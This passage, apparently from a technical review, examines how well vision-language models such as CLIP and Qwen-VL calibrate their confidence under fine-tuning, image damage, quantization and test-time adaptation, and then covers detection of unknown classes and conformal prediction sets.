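When no labelled images exist, a developer can generate them. Tu and colleagues had GPT-3 describe each class and an image generator draw the descriptions, with one picture per fine-grained class. Calibrating on these pictures reduced the average ECE on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07. It also made average confidence a fair estimate of accuracy, with a typical error of 6 points instead of 16. Average confidence could therefore help developers choose between models without labels. Results varied by subject, and for the set of living things ECE fell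 only from 0.22 to 0.12.

### What fine-tuning does to confidence

Tu and colleagues' two papers on CLIP's robustness contradict each other about how fine-tuning on ImageNet affects calibration. *A Closer Look* states that fine-tuned CLIP models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error, while the extended study states that calibration error increases on every test set. The extended study is very probably right, and "lower" in the earlier paper looks like a mistake for "higher". Both papers describe a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, which makes sense only if calibration gets worse as accuracy improves. The earlier paper also adds that "some" fine-tuned models are better calibrated than their zero-shot versions, which would be an odd remark if most of them were.

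The training loss also gives a reason to expect calibration error to rise. Once a model classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the correct class's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss, −log p, from 0.105 to 0.010. The model then becomes overconfident on new images too, including those it gets wrong.

How much fine-tuning harms calibration depends on the method. In the extended study, FLYP, which keeps CLIP's contrastive loss, increased calibration error and left the model overconfident after temperature scaling. Training the output layer first raised the error slightly, as did WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but temperature scaling corrected this in both cases. CoOp and PromptSRC, which learn prompts, and Tip-Adapter all train few or no parameters, and they kept the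 model well calibrated.

In Goyal and colleagues' comparison with averaged weights, FLYP was about one percentage point more accurate than training the output layer first. That seems a small advantage to give up if people will act on the model's confidence.

### Classes absent from fine-tuning

Those tests cover only ImageNet's own classes, but CLIP users can add a class at any time by typing its name. Suppose a developer tunes CLIP on 100 bird species, and a user later adds 20 more. Confidence depends on the differences between the highest similarity and the others, divided by the temperature. Tuning changes these differences for every species whose text vector it moves, including species absent from the tuning data.

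In an invented example, CLIP is tuned on 100 species and then also used to identify added species that were not in the tuning data. Before tuning, a photograph of an added species has a similarity to the right name that is 0.02 higher than its similarity to the only other plausible name. With CLIP's temperature at 0.01, this gives a confidence of 88%, and the model is right 88% of the time. Tuning pushes the text vectors apart, which raises the difference to 0.03 and the confidence to 95%. Accuracy on the 100 tuned species also rises to 95%, so confidence matches accuracy for them. Accuracy on the added species stays at 88% because the model has seen no new examples of them, so it is now overconfident on these species. If tuning had moved their text vectors closer together, the model would have become underconfident instead.

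Ordinary temperature scaling does not correct this problem because it is fitted on the tuned species, where confidence already matches accuracy, so the temperature stays at 0.01. Shift-aware calibration lets the temperature depend on how far a class or an image lies from the tuning data, measured, for example, by the distance between a new class's text vector and those of the tuned classes. In the example, a temperature of 0.015 for the added species would bring their confidence back to 88%. This corrects the confidence but not the wrong labels, and it works only if distance from the tuning data predicts overconfidence. A few dozen labelled photographs of the added species would give a more direct correction.

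### Stated and internal confidence in generative models

Generative models offer two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which some commercial services don't reveal. Researchers combine the probabilities of an n-token answer in different ways:

```
arithmetic mean = (1/n) · Σ_t p_t

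geometric mean  = exp( (1/n) · Σ_t log p_t )
```

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.98, the arithmetic mean is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.79, but the probability of the whole answer is only 0.49. Both means understate the doubt about the second token. The whole-answer probability can understate the model's confidence, because a model that is sure it sees a sofa may split its probability between "sofa" and "couch".

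In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on damaged images. Ferdous gave Qwen2-VL-2B 100 food photographs, each with four possible names, and applied six kinds of damage at three strengths. Internal confidence was the arithmetic mean over the answer's tokens. The table shows results for the clean images and some of the harder conditions.

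| Condition | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strongest motion blur | 93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest resampling | 92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest low light | 22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when only 22% of the answers were right. In most conditions, internal confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. Some of these figures are weak evidence because an accuracy of 99% on 100 images leaves only one wrong answer. Internal confidence also did better in the conditions with 7 to 13 errors, which provide stronger evidence.

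A second small model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence in only one of 15 trial attempts. Its internal confidence was less useful than Qwen2-VL's, with an AUROC of 0.77 on clean images and 0.54 in the lowest light.

Ferdous concludes that neither kind of confidence is safe in severe darkness. His follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, makes the evidence for this less clear. It reports 60% accuracy for the same Qwen2-VL-2B model in the strongest low light, where the first experiment reported 22%, although both describe the same images and damage. Some of the difference may arise because the follow-up also accepts replies that contain only the name of a dish, without the requested format. If the first experiment marked right answers as wrong, the model's internal confidence would seem less reliable than it was. Accuracy still fell sharply in both experiments, so checking an image's brightness before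 using the model is a sensible precaution.

Proprietary models may also be poorly calibrated. Ferdous cites a 2025 experiment in which Borszukovszki and colleagues asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence about corrupted images. The models stayed overconfident, and their calibration worsened as the corruption increased. Models that more often refused to answer were better calibrated.

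### When temperature scaling makes things worse

Ferdous also tried temperature scaling on Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence. The temperature fitted on clean images was 0.5, which squares the odds, so a stated confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 98.8% (81 to 1). That is almost exactly the model's accuracy on clean images, and the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002.

In the strongest low light, the same correction raised stated confidence from 87% to about 98%, while accuracy was 22%. The ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756, and it also rose in four of the other damaged conditions, all of which had accuracy of 93% or lower. A correction that suits clean images therefore worsens calibration where confidence should be lower, and here the stated confidence barely changes with the damage.

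### Model size and 4-bit weights

Developers often shrink a model by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous compared three versions of Qwen2-VL that fit on a 16 GB graphics card. The figures are averages over the same 19 conditions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Replies with a readable confidence (%) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
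| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4 | 99 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8 | 64 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Quantizing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but made its internal confidence much less useful. The larger quantized model did best on every measure. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the difference between these versions.

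Ferdous then set a confidence threshold at which each model answered questions on 90% of the clean images, and kept it for the damaged ones. Under the strongest glare, the larger model answered 44% of the questions and made no mistakes. The small quantized model answered 65% and got 18% of those wrong. The larger model's result is encouraging, but it is based on only about 44 answers, so the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

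He recommends using limited memory for more parameters instead of higher precision. The evidence supports this for this family, but it comes from one set of 100 food photographs. It also doesn't show how quantization affects a larger model's confidence, because the comparison doesn't include a 16-bit version of the model with 7 billion parameters.

### A confidence of 0.999 for every answer

A newer model from the same family gave a very different result. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also with 4-bit weights, on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a collection of short questions about photographs. Its internal confidence, here the geometric mean, averaged 0.999, and every answer fell into the bin above 0.9. Only 55.6% of the answers were right, so the sum has a single term:

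```
ECE = (2000 / 2000) · | 0.556 − 0.999 | = 0.443
```

On 2,000 image captions, the confidence was just as high, but the ECE was only 0.087 because 91% of the captions counted as correct. Erol's scoring accepted any caption that shared one content word with the reference, so the low ECE reflects lenient scoring rather than confidence that better tracks the model's errors. SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, was overconfident on the questions (ECE 0.228) and severely underconfident on the captions (0.431), where long answers lower the average probability.

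Erol cautions that combining token probabilities over short answers may have caused part of the saturation at 0.999, but he writes elsewhere in the paper that the finding would hold under any reasonable measure. Arithmetic supports the second claim. If one token had a probability of 0.5 and all the others had a probability of 1, the answer would need almost 700 tokens for the geometric mean to reach 0.999. The answers were short, so their individual token probabilities must have been close to 1.

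That doesn't prove the model was so certain. Software can return token probabilities after decoding has sharpened them, and a temperature near zero pushes the most likely token's probability towards 1 whatever the model computed. Anyone who sees such uniform values should check for this first, especially since internal confidence worked well for Ferdous's quantized 7-billion-parameter model.

Erol concludes that the confidence carries no information for deciding which answers to accept. In practice, no ordinary threshold would help, because any threshold clearly below 0.999 accepts every answer. However, ECE can't show that this information is absent. Confidences of 0.9985 and 0.9995 fall into the same bin, but correct answers could still tend to get the higher values, which only a measure such as AUROC would detect.

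### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence need not stay as poor as in these experiments. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained Qwen3-VL models to describe the image first and then reason about it, and to give a separate confidence for each step. A wrong answer can come from misreading a diagram or from bad reasoning about a diagram read correctly, and a single number doesn't distinguish the two. Their method, also called VL-Calibration, uses reinforcement learning, which makes responses with a high reward more likely. In simplified form, the reward is

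```
C = 2 · v · r / (v + r)

reward = a · y − b · (C − y)² − d · (v − S)²
```

Here v is the visual confidence, r is the reasoning confidence, and C is the overall confidence. y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a, b and d are fixed weights. The formula keeps C close to the lower of the two confidences, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45 instead of the ordinary average of 0.6. Because the penalty on C is squared, a model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question minimises its expected penalty by stating an overall confidence of 0.7.

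There are no labels for whether the model read each image correctly, so S is used as a proxy. S is high when hiding 80% of the image changes the model's token probabilities a lot, and when the model has little uncertainty about its own description. Xiao and colleagues report that S agreed better with another model's judgements of the descriptions than several alternatives did. However, a model can rely heavily on an image, have little uncertainty and still misread it, and S would then reward false confidence.

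The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematical and visual reasoning.

| Model | Version | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, stated | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Original | 51.6 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best competing method | 70.4 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 61.0 | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best competing method | 73.1 | 0.670 | 0.171 |
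| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Before this training, both models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers, much as Ferdous found with older models. Training improved it considerably. AUROC is the clearest evidence of this, because part of the fall in ECE must come from higher accuracy. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right, even if its stated confidence doesn't change.

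Some of the original models' ECE values also look doubtful. On the geometry benchmark Geo3K, the original 4B model has an accuracy of 51.4%, an AUROC of 0.504 and an ECE of 0.773. If confidence is almost unrelated to correctness, every bin has an accuracy of about 51%, and the ECE can't be much higher than 0.51. Replies without a readable confidence may have distorted the figure. The comparison with the best competing method is a safer guide to what the method adds. In that comparison, ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.098 for the 4B model and from 0.171 to 0.071 for the 8B model.

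The averages also hide a large calibration failure on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam-style questions. The trained 4B model answered 45.8% of them correctly and still had an ECE of 0.335. None of the 13 benchmarks tests darkness, glare or the other kinds of image damage that Ferdous used, so a developer would have to check separately whether the trained model's confidence falls when the image gets worse.

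## Adapting to unlabelled images after deployment

Fine-tuning and temperature scaling usually need labelled images, which a developer may not have for a new camera or hospital. Test-time adaptation changes the model, or corrects its predictions, using only the unlabelled images that arrive after deployment. Some methods adapt to each image separately, then restore the original model. Online methods carry information from earlier images to later ones. The experiments below all use contrastive models such as CLIP as classifiers.

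### Test-time prompt tuning

Researchers usually compare new methods with test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022. TPT is a form of prompt learning that needs no labels, so it changes only the prompt vectors. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, describe the standard procedure for each image:

1. Make 64 versions (views) of the image, one almost unchanged and 63 randomly distorted.
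2. Classify every view and compute the entropy of its class probabilities.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which are the most confident ones.
4. Average the class probabilities of these views and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Change the prompt vectors by one gradient step that lowers this entropy.
6. Classify the almost unchanged view with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt.

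In simplified form, with p̄ as the average over the kept views,

```
H(p̄) = − Σ_k p̄_k · log p̄_k

new prompt = prompt − (step size) · ∂H(p̄)/∂prompt
```

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the average is low only if the kept views are confident and agree with one another. If CLIP narrowly misclassifies the original image but most of the confident views favour the right class, the step can correct the error.

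### How minimising entropy reinforces an error

The step can also do the opposite, because nothing in the formula depends on the true label. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the kept views give "dog" an average of 60%. Let z be the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat", and p the probability of "dog":

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

∂H/∂z = −z · p · (1 − p)
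```

At 60%, z is 0.405 and the derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −0.405 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about −0.097, so raising z lowers the entropy. If training could adjust z directly with a step size of 5, the first step would raise "dog" to 71% and the second to 86%. The entropy would fall from 0.67 to 0.41, which is the goal of the adaptation, but the model would be more confident in the wrong answer because the updates don't depend on the true label.

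### Caches and training-free corrections

Cache methods don't change the model's weights and instead use stored information from earlier images. One of them, TDA, stores the features of confidently classified images under their predicted classes, then raises a class's score when a new image resembles that class's stored features. This can help the system adapt to how a class looks through a particular camera, but if an image is confidently misclassified, its features are stored under the wrong class.

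Other methods need no training and no running memory. ZERO keeps the confident views, as TPT does, but lets them vote instead of changing the prompt. DRC, from Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, estimates two corrections once from a set of unlabelled target images:

```
f̂ = f − β · b(f),  rescaled to length 1

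new score of class c = score computed from f̂ − log π_c
```

f is the image's feature vector, and b(f) is a weighted average of the mean features of groups of similar target images. Subtracting part of b(f) from f removes some of what these images have in common, such as a visual style. π_c is the share of predictions that go to class c, with confident predictions counting more. Subtracting its logarithm lowers the scores of classes that CLIP predicts often, relative to the scores of other classes.

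This second correction makes sense if the classes are about equally common. But if 90% of patients are healthy, and the model correctly predicts that proportion, the correction multiplies the odds of disease by nine.

With a ViT-B/16 encoder, DRC raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 64.6% to 68.7%. The class correction alone reached 68.4% and the feature correction alone 67.0%. Some of the gain may come from DRC's use of prompt templates written for each dataset and its averaging of each image with its mirror image, because the 64.6% baseline was taken from the original TPT paper. DRC also isn't entirely label-free, since Seol and colleagues chose β and the number of groups using validation accuracy.

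### Gains over the earliest method

Papers in this field often copy baseline figures from older papers. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, therefore reran eight one-image methods and seven online methods under the same conditions. They used 15 datasets: ImageNet, four of its variants, and ten others covering subjects such as pets, aircraft and satellite images. The table gives some results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder.

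| Method | Type | Ten datasets (%) | ImageNet and variants (%) | ECE, ten datasets | ECE, ImageNet and variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | – | 55.8 | 44.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| TPT | one image | 57.8 | 47.2 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| C-TPT | one image | 57.4 | 46.2 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ZERO | one image | 55.8 | 47.5 | – | – |
| TDA | online | 58.1 | 45.8 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| BoostAdapter | online | 58.6 | 48.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
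| ECALP | online | 59.4 | 46.1 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

TPT gained 2 to 3 points over unadapted CLIP. With this encoder, no later one-image method beat TPT on the ten datasets, and the best of them beat it by only 0.3 points on ImageNet and its variants. Online methods beat TPT by up to 1.6 points on the ten datasets and up to 0.9 on ImageNet and its variants.

Progress looks more real with other encoders. On SigLIP, ZERO averaged 73.5% on the ImageNet group, compared with 69.9% for TPT and 69.0% without adaptation, although most of this gain came from ImageNet-A. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 methods with a ViT-B/16 encoder. TPS, which shifts the class text vectors instead of the prompt, beat TPT by 3.1 points on four ImageNet variants.

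Sheng and colleagues also adapted models already fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them on the other ten datasets. TPT gained 0.9 points on CoOp and 0.7 on MaPLe, two kinds of learned prompt, and lost 0.3 on TeCoA, a model trained to resist adversarial examples. They conclude that both one-image and online methods combine poorly with fine-tuning. This holds for most one-image methods, but ECALP still gained 2.3, 3.2 and 5.0 points on the three models, compared with 3.5 on plain CLIP. None of these models had been fine-tuned on the test datasets, so a developer who has tuned a model for a specific task can't assume a similar gain.

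### What drives the gains

Huang and colleagues varied the parts of TPT and TPS separately. Raising the number of update steps from 1 to 20 increased TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as long. TPS gained less than 0.8 points from additional steps. Using more views with a single step added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, and keeping only confident views added about 3.0 points for TPT and 7.8 for TPS.

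They conclude that the views matter more than the optimisation. That is clearly true of TPS, but in TPT the views and the optimisation gave gains of about the same size. ZERO is better evidence for the general claim because it makes no updates and still beats TPT by a point on the four ImageNet variants. Much of prompt tuning's gain seems to come from using several views of an image and ignoring the unclear ones.

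Which method worked best depended on the kind of shift:

| Method | What it adapts | ImageNet variants (%) | Ten datasets (%) | Corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | – | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | prompt | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | class text vectors | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | nothing (views vote) | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| OnZeta | predictions, from earlier images | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
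| DeYO | normalisation layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

Adjusting a network's normalisation layers helps most with corruptions such as noise and blur, because these directly disturb the internal features that the layers rescale. The wrong method can make a model much less accurate. R-TPT, a version of prompt tuning designed to resist adversarial examples, scored 59.6% on the ImageNet variants but only 4.5% on corruptions, far below unadapted CLIP. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect therefore has a good reason not to adapt the model.

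### Confidence after adaptation

Every method for which Sheng and colleagues measured calibration had a higher average ECE than unadapted CLIP. ECALP, the most accurate method on the ten datasets, had the worst calibration.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect from the cat-and-dog example on real photographs, by separating changes in confidence from changes in the predicted class. On ImageNet-A, TPT left the predicted class unchanged for 83% of the images. Accuracy on those images therefore couldn't change, but average confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 0.105. With TPS, confidence rose by almost 30 points on the images whose predicted class stayed the same.

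In *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often an adapted answer was both wrong and more confident than the answer before adaptation. Their classifier combines predictions from an image branch and a text branch, and adaptation changes how much weight each branch gets. Minimising entropy produced such answers in 46.5% of cases when the prompts were altered, and in 58.6% when the images were corrupted as well. Their method gives less weight to the branch whose predictions have drifted more from their recent pattern, and it reduced these figures to 28.2% and 49.1%.

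Chen and colleagues write that the increase in correct answers does not fully explain this reduction, but their error rates suggest that it explains nearly all of it. With altered prompts, the method cut errors from 56.0% to 34.5%, but if both figures are shares of all predictions, the share of wrong answers that had gained confidence fell only from 83% to 82%. With corrupted images as well, it fell from 85% to 84%.

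### Restoring the original uncertainty

Since zero-shot CLIP is often fairly well calibrated, two of the proposed remedies use its original predictions as a reference. Jiang and colleagues' method, ZAEC, compares the entropy of each prediction before and after adaptation. If adaptation lowered it, ZAEC raises the temperature for that image until the entropy returns to its original value:

```
choose T ≥ 1 so that  H( softmax(z_adapted / T) ) = H( p_zero-shot )
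```

In the cat-and-dog example, this returns the confidence to 60% and keeps the prediction as "dog". ZAEC never changes the predicted class, so it keeps any accuracy gained from adaptation. On the four ImageNet variants, it reduced TPT's average ECE from 0.121 to 0.056 and TPS's from 0.285 to 0.082, compared with 0.050 for unadapted CLIP.

ZAEC worsens calibration when the original model was underconfident. On Caltech101, a set of everyday object categories, a method called DPE had reduced expected calibration error from 0.051 to 0.017, but ZAEC raised it to 0.054.

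Liang and colleagues' CoTS also fits a temperature for each image, but matches confidence rather than entropy, using the most confident of the distorted views. It lowered TPT's ECE from 0.119 to 0.053 on the ImageNet variants and from 0.113 to 0.043 on a group of 11 datasets, again without changing accuracy. Several older methods add a penalty to the tuning that keeps the class text vectors apart. They improve calibration partly by giving up the accuracy gained through adaptation. One of them, O-TPT, reached an ECE of 0.050 on the ImageNet variants, but its accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 60.7% for TPT and 57.2% for unadapted CLIP.

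A third approach adds a second encoder trained on images alone. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, found that entropy minimisation on corrupted images left CLIP with an accuracy of about 25% and an ECE of 0.400, with many wrong answers above 95% confidence. Averaging CLIP's class scores with scores from a frozen DINOv2 encoder lowered the ECE to 0.210. Changing the training objective alone lowered it to 0.101, and the complete method, CDIM, reached 0.048. The new objective leaves out the images with the least confident predictions when it sharpens predictions, and rewards spreading predictions evenly over the classes in each batch. This reward for even predictions suits ImageNet-C, where all classes are equally common, but could do harm in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

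These results for ZAEC, CoTS and CDIM come from the groups that developed the methods. Two separate groups got similar results from the basic idea that ZAEC and CoTS share, which gives both methods some support. Some older remedies have done less well when tested by other groups. SaLS, which restores the original range of the class scores, lowered TPT's ECE on the ImageNet variants only from 0.119 to 0.110 in Liang and colleagues' test and from 0.121 to 0.100 in Jiang and colleagues'. C-TPT, the earliest of the penalty methods, improved on TPT's calibration in Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, but in Huang and colleagues' tests it was less accurate than unadapted CLIP.

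### Validating a model that changes

In critical uses, people normally test a model before deployment and rely on it to behave the same way afterwards. A model that keeps adapting differs from the one they tested. In medicine, rules on changing an approved device may also restrict this adaptation.

Adaptation can drastically reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues let TPT's updates accumulate instead of restoring the prompt after each image, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and eventually to about 3%. In Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, DPE, which gradually adjusts its class vectors, lowered the TeCoA model's accuracy on pet breeds from 76% to 3%.

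Online methods can also give the same image different answers depending on which images came before it. Two patients with identical scans could receive different results because one arrived after a series of unusual cases. When Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the stream, one cache method's accuracy on unaltered satellite images fell from 36% to 15%, below the 23% of unadapted CLIP.

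Their benchmark used a fixed image order, so it can't show how much the order matters, and Chen and colleagues leave this question open for their own method. Huang and colleagues tested streams in which images of the same class arrived close together. Most online methods stayed near the accuracy of unadapted CLIP, and their accuracy fell as the clustering increased, though it didn't collapse. Gains measured on a shuffled test set may therefore not appear in a clinic that sees similar patients on the same day.

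One-image methods avoid this problem. If the system restores the original model for each image and always generates the same views, an image always gets the same answer, and a developer can validate the procedure like an ordinary model. The same is true of DRC once its corrections are fixed. To validate an online method, a developer would have to test it on many streams, with images in different orders and some damaged or unusual cases. Saving the cache or the adapted weights with each decision would let an investigator reproduce an error.

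## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and giving prediction sets

A developer who decides not to adapt a model after deployment can still add checks that leave the model unchanged, so its earlier validation still applies. A detector can reject images that belong to none of the listed classes, a prediction set can give several labels instead of one, and some methods estimate accuracy at a new site before anyone has labelled images there.

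### Scores for unknown classes

The X-ray network described at the start had to call a collapsed lung healthy, pneumonia or tuberculosis. A detector of unknown classes gives each image a score and refers it to a person if the score is below a threshold. For contrastive models, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which uses the highest softmax probability over the class names:

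```
S(x) = max_k p(k|x)        accept x if S(x) ≥ threshold
```

As in the earlier softmax example, an image whose similarities to the names are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 gets the same 95% score as one with similarities of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10, even though the second image fits every name worse.

One remedy is to add negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes, to the softmax alongside the class names. If the second image has a similarity of 0.22 with the negative label "toaster", its probability for the first class falls from 95% to under 2%. If the first image has a similarity of 0.20 with "toaster", its probability stays at 95%.

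*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents NegLabel, which takes a vast number of negative labels from text databases. *NegAS* (2026), which applies the idea to object detection, uses a language model to generate candidate labels and compares each with every class name. It keeps the candidates with the smallest minimum similarity to the class names. As written, this rule could keep a near-synonym of one class because it is dissimilar to another class, so ranking candidates by their highest similarity would seem safer.

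*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tests nine detectors based on CLIP. In the easy test, all of ImageNet's classes are known and the unknown images come from other collections, such as a set of textures. A harder test splits ImageNet's classes into known and unknown so that close relatives are separated. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is unknown.

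The table gives AUROC as a percentage, this time for separating known classes from unknown ones, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | What it adds to the class names | Easy unknowns | Close relatives | Close relatives, new styles | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | nothing | 90.5 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | words from text databases | 94.8 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
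| EOE | names suggested by a language model | 93.1 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 55.5 |
| CLIPN | training to say "no" | 93.8 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| NegPrompt | prompts learned from 16 images per class | 92.7 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

NegLabel works best on easy unknowns but does worse than MCM on close relatives. This makes sense, because a Great Pyrenees looks more like a dalmatian than like most things named in a text database. NegPrompt is the best on close relatives but the worst of these five on wildlife camera images, so a developer can't choose a detector based on one benchmark.

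Detection results on satellite images are barely better than guessing. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 20% of the known satellite images correctly, and a model that can hardly recognise the known classes has little basis for detecting a new one. *COOkeD* (2025) criticises the usual practice of testing zero-shot detectors within CLIP's "comfort zone" and ignoring classification accuracy. But better classification doesn't guarantee better detection. On the wildlife photographs, learning prompts from 16 images per class raised accuracy from 8% to 41% at familiar cameras, while AUROC fell from 76.4% to 71.4%.

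### A known class in a new style

A drawing of a dalmatian may be in an unfamiliar style, but the system should accept it because "dalmatian" is still the right answer. In the new-styles test, Noda and colleagues added renditions, corrupted images and newly collected photographs to both the known and the unknown classes. All nine detectors got worse, by between 3.7 points (NegLabel) and 7.3 points, so they partly mistake a new style for a new class.

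The same distinction applies in hospitals. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies a known condition recorded by a different imaging device as a covariate shift.

A detector of unknown classes that works as intended will not flag an image just because it came from a new scanner. Someone who wants a warning about every unfamiliar image therefore needs a separate test for changes in image features, like the tests that Roschewitz and colleagues used on mammograms.

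### Letting a generative model name the outliers

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative vision-language model, LLaVA, to suggest the negative labels. Its method, MM-OOD, has two branches. One branch, for unknowns that resemble the known classes, gives LLaVA a typical image of each class and prompts it for similar-looking things from other categories, such as a grey wolf for a husky.

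When Xu and colleagues wanted more distant unknowns, showing LLaVA known images kept its suggestions too close to them. The second branch therefore starts from broad categories, has LLaVA suggest something unrelated, and asks an image generator to draw it. LLaVA then sees the drawing and proposes the final label. CLIP does the actual detection, so LLaVA isn't needed once the labels exist:

```
S(x) = highest p among known names − 0.25 · highest p among outlier names
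```

On two small sets of similar ImageNet classes, MM-OOD wrongly accepted 4.5% of unknown images at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones. MCM accepted 7.4% and EOE 6.7%.

The gain on distant unknowns is less convincing. Across four sets of known classes (birds, cars, food and pets), MM-OOD wrongly accepted 1.43% of unknown images on average. The paper's text gives this average as 4.33%, but in its table that figure is for only one of the four collections of unknown images. Using CLIP's highest raw similarity, with no negative labels, gave 1.59%, and EOE gave 1.65%. Raw similarity is low when an image fits every name badly, but the softmax discards that information.

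With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, MM-OOD still accepted 57% of unknown images, compared with 58% for EOE. If 100 of every 10,000 images were unknown, MM-OOD would flag about 43 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 known images, so only 8% of its warnings would be right. The labels LLaVA suggested may be part of the problem. EOE's AUROC was about 84% in this experiment, where it used LLaVA's labels, and 93% in Noda and colleagues' easy test, although the two tests used partly different unknown images.

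A developer needs images of known classes from the deployment site to set the threshold. If the threshold is set on clean photographs and the site's camera produces blurry ones, the detector may reject far more than 5% of known images. The detector also can't catch ordinary errors, such as pneumonia classified as tuberculosis, when the image closely matches the wrong class name.

Generative models that answer in text have no fixed list of classes, so they need another way to flag unreliable answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, compute two scores from the features entering the model's output layer. Conflict is high when some features strongly support an answer and others strongly oppose it, and ignorance is high when there is little evidence. They report that made-up content was associated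 with high conflict, and failures on unfamiliar inputs with high ignorance. They say that recent work on generative models uses "out of distribution" to mean changes in style or quality. These results may therefore not carry over to new classes. The method also needs access to the model's internal features, which closed commercial services normally don't provide.

### Conformal prediction

Even when the right class is on the list, the most probable label may be wrong. Split conformal prediction therefore returns a prediction set, which is built to contain the true label with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works with any classifier:

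1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model does badly on it, such as s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up, as the threshold q. This is roughly the (1 − α) quantile.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one, and return every label with a score of at most q.

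With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. For an X-ray to which the model gives 60% for pneumonia, 30% for healthy and 10% for tuberculosis, the set contains pneumonia and healthy.

The guarantee, for a random image X with true label Y and prediction set C(X), is

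```
P( Y in C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α
```

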